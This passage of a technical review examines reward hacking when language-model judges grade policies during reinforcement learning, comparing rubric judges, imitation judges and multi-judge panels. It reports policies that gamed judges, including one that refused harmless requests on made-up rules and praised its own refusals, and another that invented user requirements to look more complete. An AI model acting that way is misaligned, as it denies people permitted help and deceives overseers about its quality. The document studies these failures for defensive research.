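After step 200, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini lost about a fifth of what it had gained on HealthBench, although its training reward peaked at or near the end of the run. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until about step 350 and then levelled off. On both measures, even the policy with the weaker judge ended well above its starting point. Each combination had only one run, so chance may account for some of the difference between the judges.

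### Credit for answers that almost qualify

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into types. The examples in this table are invented:

| Type of failure | Share of cases | Example |
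|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a diagnosis and the reason for it, but the answer gives only the diagnosis. |
| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning not to drive, but the answer says only that the drug causes drowsiness. |
| A related point counts as the exact one | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a particular blood test, but the answer recommends blood tests in general. |

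Every judge had instructions to accept a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them, so clearer wording may not prevent the first type. All three types involve answers that nearly meet the criterion, unlike self-praise or stray symbols. A policy can produce such answers just by covering many topics loosely.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions with both judges. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the three types are general weaknesses of judging by rubric. If so, the members of a panel are likely to share them. The similar proportions could also come partly from the method, because the same model described every failure and its instructions assumed that the panel was right.

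### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts, who had labelled about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each subject. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 on the criteria the experts passed and its F1 on those they failed.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
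| Single panel judges | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so these figures give no reason to assume the panel is right when the two disagree. Some of the 15–21% exploitation under GPT-OSS-120B may be the panel's mistakes. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because that model agreed less with the experts and the HealthBench scores also fell.

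In a separate test, each panel judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, which is much closer agreement than the scores above might suggest. The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable because the test used a different measure and different answers, but the result fits Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that judges agree with each other more than with people. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from a policy trained against a judge.

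### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Three frontier judges are expensive to run at every check, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that requires no judge. They show the policy the rubric along with the prompt and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy, with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

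The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with access to the rubric. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. These answers are hard to match. The panel scored the untrained medical policy's answers at 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without the rubric. In the GPT-4o-mini run, training never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

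In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the gap stopped closing or widened again partway through training, with no sign in the training reward that the run should stop. A developer could use the gap to decide when to end a run without paying for a panel.

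The method needs access to the policy's probabilities, which developers have for their own models. It also assumes the rubric is good, so a policy that moves toward answers written for a poor rubric would appear to be improving.

### Better by the rubric but worse overall

A poor rubric is a real concern, as a further test of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B showed. The three panel models compared its answers to 500 prompts with those of the untrained policy. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

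| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or other unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is much harder to list in advance every way an answer could mislead than to list what a good answer should mention. Over training, the share of "presence" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more factual claims,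 including more false ones.

A better judge reduced this problem but did not solve it. In medicine, the policy lost more than two points in overall quality when trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and about one point with GPT-OSS-120B. Even in the best of the four runs, which used GPT-OSS-120B in science, the trained model beat its starting point on only 37.6% of prompts when the judges had no rubric.

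The judges without a rubric were not entirely neutral either. They were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Most doctors would probably agree with that rule, but it favours the untrained policy's style. No people compared the full answers. The conflict was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy lost 0.24 points overall although its HealthBench score had risen by nearly half. HealthBench can't resolve the conflict, because about three quarters of the weight in its criteria also goes to including content.

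Replacing the training judge with the panel would not have removed this conflict, but better rubrics might have reduced it. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which rubrics written using reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 35.9, versus 32.0 for rubrics written without them. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalize specific faults, but they did not test this.

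### Small judges that imitate a stronger one

In Scale AI's runs, the training judges had not learned from the panel. When a training judge has learned to imitate a stronger judge, developers may be tempted to use that stronger judge as the reference too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement at Meta and Yale in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of Scale AI's two training judges.

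GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce the scores. Some of these imitation judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and they learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores. The reasoning judges then went through a round of reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (judge's score − GPT-OSS-120B's score)² / 81

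If a judge gave 5 to an answer that GPT-OSS-120B had scored 8, its reward would be 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. This round mainly made the judges return their scores in the right format.

Each imitation judge then supplied the reward for training policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

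| Imitation judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B before training | GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
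| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

The policies hacked every judge that did not reason. Most reached the maximum training reward of 9 while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for them fell. Larger judges allowed those scores to peak higher and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it. Neither did KL penalties of four strengths or rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B.

In the runs with the two judges that had imitated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who looked only at these scores would have considered the runs a success.

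### High scores for deceptive answers

Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused harmless requests based on rules it had made up, and added text praising its own refusals.

GPT-OSS-120B gave these answers high scores despite instructions to look for answers designed to win a high score and rate them very poorly. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times and added warnings about this pattern, but the model still failed to detect the deception.

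The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares two models' answers. In creative writing it scored 89.6% against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, above the newer Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On difficult technical prompts it scored only 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did not reach comparable scores on the benchmark.

Another Llama policy, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. Its answers attributed extra requirements to the user and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real requests from the user, so the other model's answer looked incomplete.

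GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so its mistakes show that a deception learned from one judge can also work on another. But OpenAI released both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B in 2025. The published scores don't show whether judges from Anthropic or Google, or current frontier models, would have made the same mistakes.

It is also unclear why only the judges with imitated reasoning led to this result. They may have copied their teacher's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that answers that fooled them also fooled GPT-OSS-120B. Another possibility is that the other judges had cruder flaws, which the policies learned to exploit first, and that these exploits did not work on GPT-OSS-120B. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

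Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning, training 8B judges on reasoning that averaged 43, 200 or 982 tokens. Policies hacked the judge with the shortest reasoning most severely, and only those trained against the judge with the longest reasoning received very high average scores from GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who kept improving the imitation in this way would see the reference judge's scores rise, whether or not the answers were good.

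### Why agreement on fixed answers is a poor guide

The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more than the 4B judge with imitated reasoning did, but the two judges had very different effects on the policies. *Checking the Checkers* cites a similar case in which a judge using checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies.

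*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports a similar mismatch for rubrics. Its researchers trained small policies with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results. The judge marked each criterion true or false in one set of runs and scored it from 0 to 10 in the other. In all four settings, the scores matched the majority verdict of three stronger models less often than the true-or-false judgments did. Training on the scores still led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the scores produced fewer ties between answers.

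The differences between those policies were small, and the reference judge that measured them came from the same model family as the training judge. If the two judges share a weakness, a policy that exploited it would have looked better than it was.

### Imitation judges in other studies

Only some published imitation judges have been used to train a policy. One is the 7-billion-parameter judge in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which learned from 160,000 verdicts by Qwen2.5-72B on whether an answer matched an expert-written reference answer. The answers came from a policy during its training, so the judge was exposed to how a policy's answers change over time, which may make it more robust. The judge then supplied the reward for new 7B policies on mathematics and college exam questions, and the best policies outperformed larger open models by up to 8 percentage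 points.

Qwen2.5-72B, the judge's teacher, also graded the final results. This is less worrying than in the Meta and Yale study, because the grader had reference answers and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a kappa above 0.86). But the comparison with GPT-4o tested only whether the grading was consistent, and Ackermann and colleagues found that a policy can learn to exploit a judge even when the judge is given the correct answers.

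*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) used another imitation judge to train a policy. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, learned from a 32-billion-parameter one to check all the criteria in a rubric at once, and its verdicts formed part of the reward.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simple classifier on top of an unchanged small language model learns to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts on single criteria. Computing rewards this way would take very little compute, but both test sets contain fixed answers, so the results don't show whether a policy trained against the classifier would hack it.

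All these judges imitate a single model. *SRR-Judge* (2026) cites work from 2025 that trained compact reward models on the majority votes of language models, which is closer to imitating a panel. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) found that panels of small models did not yet match panels of frontier models on individual criteria, in their verdicts or how they disagreed. It proposes training small judges on a frontier panel's verdicts as future work.

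### A judge trained on panel discussions

In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services trained one model to imitate a panel's whole discussion. Three models compare two answers independently. If they disagree, they read each other's arguments and may change their minds. If they still disagree, a final judge decides. The researchers ran the panel on 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers with human preference labels and kept about 8,500 discussions in which the panel's verdict matched the human label.

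A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to write out such a discussion by itself, playing every part. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct verdicts, useful changes of mind, discussing only when necessary, and the right format. The table shows accuracy after the imitation stage alone, for four kinds of training material:

| What the 14B judge imitated | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
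| Labels only | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| One model's reasoning | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| Independent evaluations and a majority vote | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| Full discussions | 89.5% | 83.8% |

Full discussions helped most on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores style. After reinforcement learning, the judge scored 91.3% on RewardBench, while the multi-model procedure it imitates scored 94.5%. The judge took about half as long as the procedure, 1.5 minutes per 100 comparisons instead of 2.9.

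Unlike OSReward's method of keeping nearly unanimous verdicts, keeping only the discussions that match human labels removes cases where the whole panel is wrong. But this filter checks only the verdict. In one coding example from Qian and colleagues, a speaker changes sides because of a supposed bug with negative numbers, although the program already excludes them. The program has a different flaw, so the final verdict is right and a discussion like this would pass the filter. A model trained on it could learn to accept a confident but false argument.

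Qian and colleagues tested their judge only on fixed comparisons and did not train a policy with it. One model generates all of the judge's imagined speakers, so their errors are probably much more alike than those of three separate models. The Meta and Yale results also make it risky to assume that more faithful imitation of reasoning produces a safer reward.

### Errors that reference judges share

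GPT-OSS-120B appears to be a fairly safe training judge in Scale AI's study, but in the Meta and Yale study a policy learned to fool it almost completely. The difference may come from the task, since refusing to answer would satisfy very few of Scale AI's criteria, while a single overall score leaves more room for persuasion. Run length may also matter, because Scale AI's main runs ended before step 500, and the rapid rise in the Meta and Yale runs began only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Steps in the two studies are not equivalent, but a flat exploitation rate over a short run doesn't show that the rate would stay flat in a longer one.

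When the training judge credits a criterion, the exploitation rate counts it only if every reference judge rejects it. Requiring unanimous rejection makes each reported case more credible, but a single fooled judge can keep a real exploit out of the count. Suppose the training judge wrongly credits 100 criteria, and each of three reference judges independently rejects 90% of them. All three would reject about 73, and the exploitation rate would count those. If one reference judge instead shared the training judge's mistake and accepted all 100, the rate would count none of them, even though the other two would each still reject 90.

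Reporting each reference judge's scores separately would reveal this. If two judges' scores fall during training while the third's keep rising, the policy may have found a way to exploit the third judge. When all of them give a bad answer high scores, the developer needs evidence from outside the panel, as Afrin and Shihab show.

In the Meta and Yale study, that evidence came from reading the answers. Counting refusals would have been even easier. A few test questions with known answers would probably also have exposed the policy quickly, since it would have refused many of them. An automated search can also help. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent working independently of the judge flagged all six hacked runs in Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments with planted bonuses. But those bonuses rewarded simple features such as self-praise, and a gradual loss of factual accuracy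 would be harder to spot.

The teacher is an especially poor reference for an imitation judge, because the judge was trained to agree with it and the two are likely to accept many of the same bad answers. A model that comes from another company and supplied none of the training labels would be better, although it may share some of the same weaknesses.

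## Training with several judges as the reward

A reference panel can detect some of a training judge's mistakes, but only after the policy has begun to learn them. If the panel supplies the reward instead, an answer that fools only one judge gets a lower reward from the start. Few published runs do this, and nearly all of them used small or inexpensive judges.

The idea goes back to ensembles of reward models in 2023. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with five proxy reward models, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. They compared the plain average of the scores with two more cautious rules, which were the lowest score and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the cautious rules prevented over-optimisation,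 but the plain average failed to when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem and a small KL penalty removed the rest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles whose members had separate pretraining worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. But policies still exploited biases that all the members shared, such as giving formulaic answers high scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of both results.

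### Two judges in place of one

*Judging the Judges*, by Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, is the most detailed study of language model judges used in this way. Every run starts from Qwen3-4B-Base, uses the prompts and rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, and lasts 100 steps, with 64 answers per step and no KL penalty. After the medical runs, GPT-4o-mini grades the policy's answers to 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench.

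| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.257 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted and dropped | 0.364 |

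Switching only the judge changed the policy's score by 4.3 points, more than the policy gained from training with the worst judge. The policy trained on the plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores did worse than the midpoint (0.317) between the results of training with each judge alone. A developer who knew that DeepSeek was the better judge would have got a higher score by using it alone.

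The best result came from a combination of two additions, which the researchers call RaRE. The first gives more weight to a judge that is sure of its rating. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers read the probability p(k) that it assigns to each rating k. From these probabilities they calculate:

expected rating E = sum of k × p(k)

variance V = sum of (k − E)² × p(k)

weight = 1 / (1 + V)

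The reward is the weighted average of the judges' expected ratings, divided by 5. Suppose one judge assigns all its probability to a rating of 4, while the other splits its probability equally between 1 and 3. The first has an expected rating of 4, a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. The second has an expected rating of 2, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. Their weighted average is (4 + 0.5 × 2) / 1.5 = 3.33, so the reward is 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a plain average. Gemini's interface doesn't provide these probabilities, so the researchers used a different pair of judges for this version.

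The second addition ignores answers on which the judges disagree strongly:

disagreement = (highest rating − lowest rating) ÷ 4

If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the answer receives the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, which makes its advantage zero. The threshold in the medical runs was 0.30, or a gap of more than 1.2 points. Here is how the rule changes a group of four answers when both judges are certain of their ratings:

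| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Advantage with plain average | Advantage with D dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | +1.34 | +1.23 |
| B | 4 | 4 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| C | 3 | 3 | −1.34 | −1.54 |
| D | 5 | 2 | −0.45 | 0 |

If D is a bad answer that fools judge 1, dropping it removes a penalty it deserved. But if the other answers in the group were weaker, D's average of 3.5 would earn it a positive advantage, and dropping it would prevent that. With Gemini and DeepSeek, the rule removed about 5% of the answers and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347.

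### Which judge is right when two disagree

Liu and colleagues examined what the rule discards in four further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The rule dropped about a quarter of the 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that they should not, but it argued that they could. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek 1.96. GPT-4o-mini was wrong and almost certain, so weighting by confidence wouldn't have helped. Dropping the answer kept the policy from learning it, but also discarded DeepSeek's correct verdict. The researchers warn that the rule could remove cases where only one judge detects a safety problem.

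The rule also treats a difference in strictness as disagreement. If one judge always rated answers 1.5 points higher than the other, the rule would drop every answer, even though both judges would rank the answers identically and GRPO would have cancelled the difference. Subtracting each judge's group average before comparing the ratings would avoid this. When one judge is consistently more lenient, using the stricter rating for disputed answers might also work better than discarding them. The study reports no runs with either change.

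### How reliable the gain is

GPT-4o-mini both supplied rewards in the best run and graded the results, so the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, grade the same answers again. These scores are percentages:

| Reward in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted and dropped | 36.35 | 35.45 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements dropped | 34.68 | 32.18 |
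| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 |

The best ensemble still comes first, 2.3 points ahead of DeepSeek alone. The other ensemble now scores below DeepSeek, so its apparent advantage over the best single judge depended on the grader. The policies trained with a single GPT judge lost the most, probably because they had learned to produce the kind of writing that GPT models overrate.

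On GPQA Diamond, which is scored without a judge, training with the best ensemble gave a score of 41.2%, and training with the best single judge gave 40.6%. The difference is just over half a question on the 99-question test set and was not statistically significant across five training runs. When the researchers tested individual policies with the answer options in ten different orders, the ensemble's policy scored 39.3%, the best single-judge policies 38.4% and the untrained policy 37.0%.

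A further reason for caution is how erratically the HealthBench score responds to the threshold. These results are for Gemini and DeepSeek on 1,000 prompts:

| Threshold | Answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Dropping 2% of the answers lowered the score by four points, while dropping 5% raised it by almost two, which is hard to explain. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.25 cut the score from 0.365 to 0.235, about the level of the untrained policy. The choice of weights had a similarly large effect, with the score falling from 0.336 to 0.214 when the researchers weighted each judge by the probability of its most likely rating. Yet both weighting methods give exactly the same weights in the example of the judge split between ratings of 1 and 3.

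Differences this large probably reflect luck in training at least as much as the settings themselves. The published intervals for HealthBench, about one point either way, account only for the choice of test prompts. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold for their best pair using half of the prompts and confirmed the score on the other half (0.362). This shows that the policy is good, but another run with the same settings might not produce one like it. Repeating the main comparisons several times would test this, and each run takes only about an hour on eight GPUs.

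The additions also didn't help reliably on their own. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and DeepSeek was used only to identify disagreements, the score was 34.2%, against 33.9% without DeepSeek. When the researchers dropped disagreements but used whole-number ratings from this pair, the score was 29.5%, well below the score with either judge alone.

The ensemble may still combine some of its members' strengths. Among the policies trained with a single judge, DeepSeek's scored highest on four of HealthBench's seven themes and GPT-4o-mini's on the other three, and the policy trained with their ensemble beat both on all seven. But on the 132 prompts that described real emergencies, every trained policy, including the two trained with ensembles, scored lower than the untrained one. The rubrics or the training method, rather than the judges, may have caused the drop.

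### Longer answers under every judge

All the judges also led the policy to write longer answers, though to different degrees. The table is based on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with answers cut off at 1,024 tokens:

| Training judge | Average length in characters | Answers of at least 4,000 characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,610 | 4% | 0.266 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3,016 | 16% | 0.310 |
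| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 43% | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76% | 0.317 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97% | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2% | 0.314 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with LoRA | 1,629 | 1% | 0.295 |

GPT-OSS-120B's policy scored poorly here mainly because the token limit cut off nearly all its answers. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 0.322. The ranking of judges therefore depends partly on the token limit.

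A length penalty cut GPT-4o-mini's answers by more than half without lowering the score, so most of the added text did not help on this test. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, had a similar effect on length. But it also lowered the score of the Gemini and DeepSeek ensemble from 0.330 to 0.295, the same as for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek alone. LoRA seems to limit how much the policy can learn from both good and bad judges.

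Averaging can't remove a preference for length that all the judges share, but choosing a judge with a weaker preference may help. The policy trained with Gemini as its judge kept its answers shortest during training. Among the policies trained with ensembles, the shortest answers came from the one whose ensemble included Gemini and dropped cases where the judges disagreed.

### Four evaluators in a longer run

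The Berkeley runs ended after 100 steps, perhaps too early for serious reward hacking to appear. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K problems well past the point where its accuracy stopped improving. They asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" about each solution, without giving it the answer key, and used the log probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward.

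When the policy evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with the answer key. The base model could probably already solve many of these problems, and part of the gain probably came from learning to present its answers properly. As training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times and included assurances that no other conclusion was logical.

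The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the policy itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training, as before. The policy had found patterns of empty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

Averaging logarithms gives a low probability more influence than a plain average does. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the plain average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. This fairly cautious rule still did not prevent the collapse. However, the judges were weak and one of them was the model in training, so stronger and more independent judges might have delayed the collapse.

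Rentschler and Roberts found that putting the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small share of the problems worked better than adding three evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly at 1%. They suggest that these cases anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness.

Their advantage calculation may also contribute. They subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so groups with large differences in reward have more influence. Suppose an evaluator mistakenly gives two wrong solutions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Their rewards differ by about 0.009. If an evaluator that has the correct answer gives a right solution 0.99 and a wrong one 0.001, the difference is about 6.9, more than 700 times as large. If one problem in a hundred has an evaluator with the correct answer, it could outweigh all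 the others. Ordinary GRPO would remove most of this effect, so 1% might not be enough.

### Panels that solve the problem themselves

In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), three small open models (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B) labelled 6,000 GSM8K problems by solving each one independently and taking the most common answer. The panel never read the policy's answers, so the policy couldn't influence the labels. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and Liu fine-tuned it on up to two that matched the label. This is imitation of selected answers, not reinforcement learning, so the policy had little opportunity to find errors in the labels.

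The table shows the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, in percentage points:

| Source of the labels | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own majority answer | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Three other models | +4.5 | +8.5 |
| True answers | +5.5 | +10.5 |

Training on the panel's labels gave the smaller policy most of the benefit of training on true answers. The larger policy did just as well when trained on its own majority answers, similar to what Yue and Vance found with factual questions. But each figure comes from a single run. On GSM8K, the 7B policy gained 5.7 points from the panel's labels and 1.7 from the true ones, so small differences in this experiment mean little.

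The main risk is that all the models choose the same wrong answer. Liu estimates how often this happens by multiplying the chance that all the models are wrong by the chance that they then all choose the same wrong answer. Suppose four models are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.47, the average Liu measured between models from different families. In Liu's statistical model, all four are wrong together on 6.4% of problems, compared with 0.16% if they erred independently. If a model that errs picks the most tempting wrong answer 70% of the time, all four will pick it in 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the cases where all four are wrong. They would then agree on a wrong answer to about 1.5% of all problems.

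Keeping only the labels that all judges agree on works much better in some subjects than in others. Liu also tested a stronger panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, without using it for training. Its unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. The errors on GPQA and MMLU-Pro may be partly an artefact, because the panel's overall accuracy on these tests (37% and 46%) is surprisingly low for such models. Liu inspected six of the unanimous errors on GPQA, and two were grading mistakes. In each of the other four, the models had all made the same assumption, such as that an energy should be reported per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

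### A vote followed by a proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks the most common answer to a problem before rewarding it. Its jury is a single model, whose eight solutions to the problem count as votes. A separate system translates the problem and the most common answer into the formal language Lean and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, every solution with that answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

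If the proof attempt fails, the answer may be wrong, or the system may simply have failed to translate or prove it. The researchers then give the majority answer a reward close to zero and compare the remaining answers with one another. Suppose five solutions answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9. The rewards, with the advantages that GRPO would calculate from them, are:

| Answer | Number of solutions | Reward | Advantage |
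|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | −0.002 | −0.03 |
| 15 | 2 | +0.108 | +1.20 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.204 | −2.26 |

This keeps the policy from becoming more confident in an unproved answer, but it rewards the runner-up without any evidence that it is right.

The researchers trained three policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged their scores on nine tests:

| Reward in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
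|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Vote and proof | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Language model judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |

With the proof step, the policies did about as well as with the answer key. In another version, the majority answer kept its full reward when the proof failed. According to the published formula, this version should be identical to an ordinary majority vote, but its scores of 28.3, 30.6 and 34.2 were different. Either such runs vary a lot, or the two setups differed in some other way. This makes the one- to two-point gap between the proof method and the judge less certain.

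Even the proofs were an imperfect reward. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that passed the Lean check were right, compared with 75.9% of those the language model judge accepted. If the translation is faulty, a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. Lean also can't check medical advice or creative writing, where there is no statement to prove.

### Models that train on each other's scores

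*Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (Hernandez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, for questions about images. Each model wrote 15 answers to a question, and all three scored every answer for helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the best answer with the worst and trained all three models to prefer the better one. They repeated this three times, with about 300,000 pairs in each round.

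The models' average score on 15 tests rose from about 48 to 57, with most of the gain in the first round. These tests have known answers, so the models learned more than how to get high ratings from one another. Some of the gain may have come from the data, which included the training questions for several of the tests. Vicuna's score on one of these, ScienceQA, rose from 66.8 to 86.4.

Hernandez and colleagues also compared rules for combining the judges' scores. Adjusting for disagreement worked best, the plain average was a close second, and taking the lowest score did slightly worse than the average. Leaving out each model's scores for its own answers made little difference.

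Unlike in GRPO, the models trained on fixed pairs and received new scores only at the start of each round. This gave them far fewer chances to learn to exploit a weakness the judges shared than hundreds of steps with fresh scores would have.

### No published run with a frontier panel

A limited search of research papers found no training run that used a panel of current frontier models as the reward. Two of the nearest studies used panels of strong models, but not as the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used one to check their policies. Liu used one that included Claude Opus 4.8 to choose among finished answers, where it did about as well as the panel with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A third study, by Yue and Vance, trained policies on the majority vote of five small judges, which preserved the judges' blind spot for former capitals.

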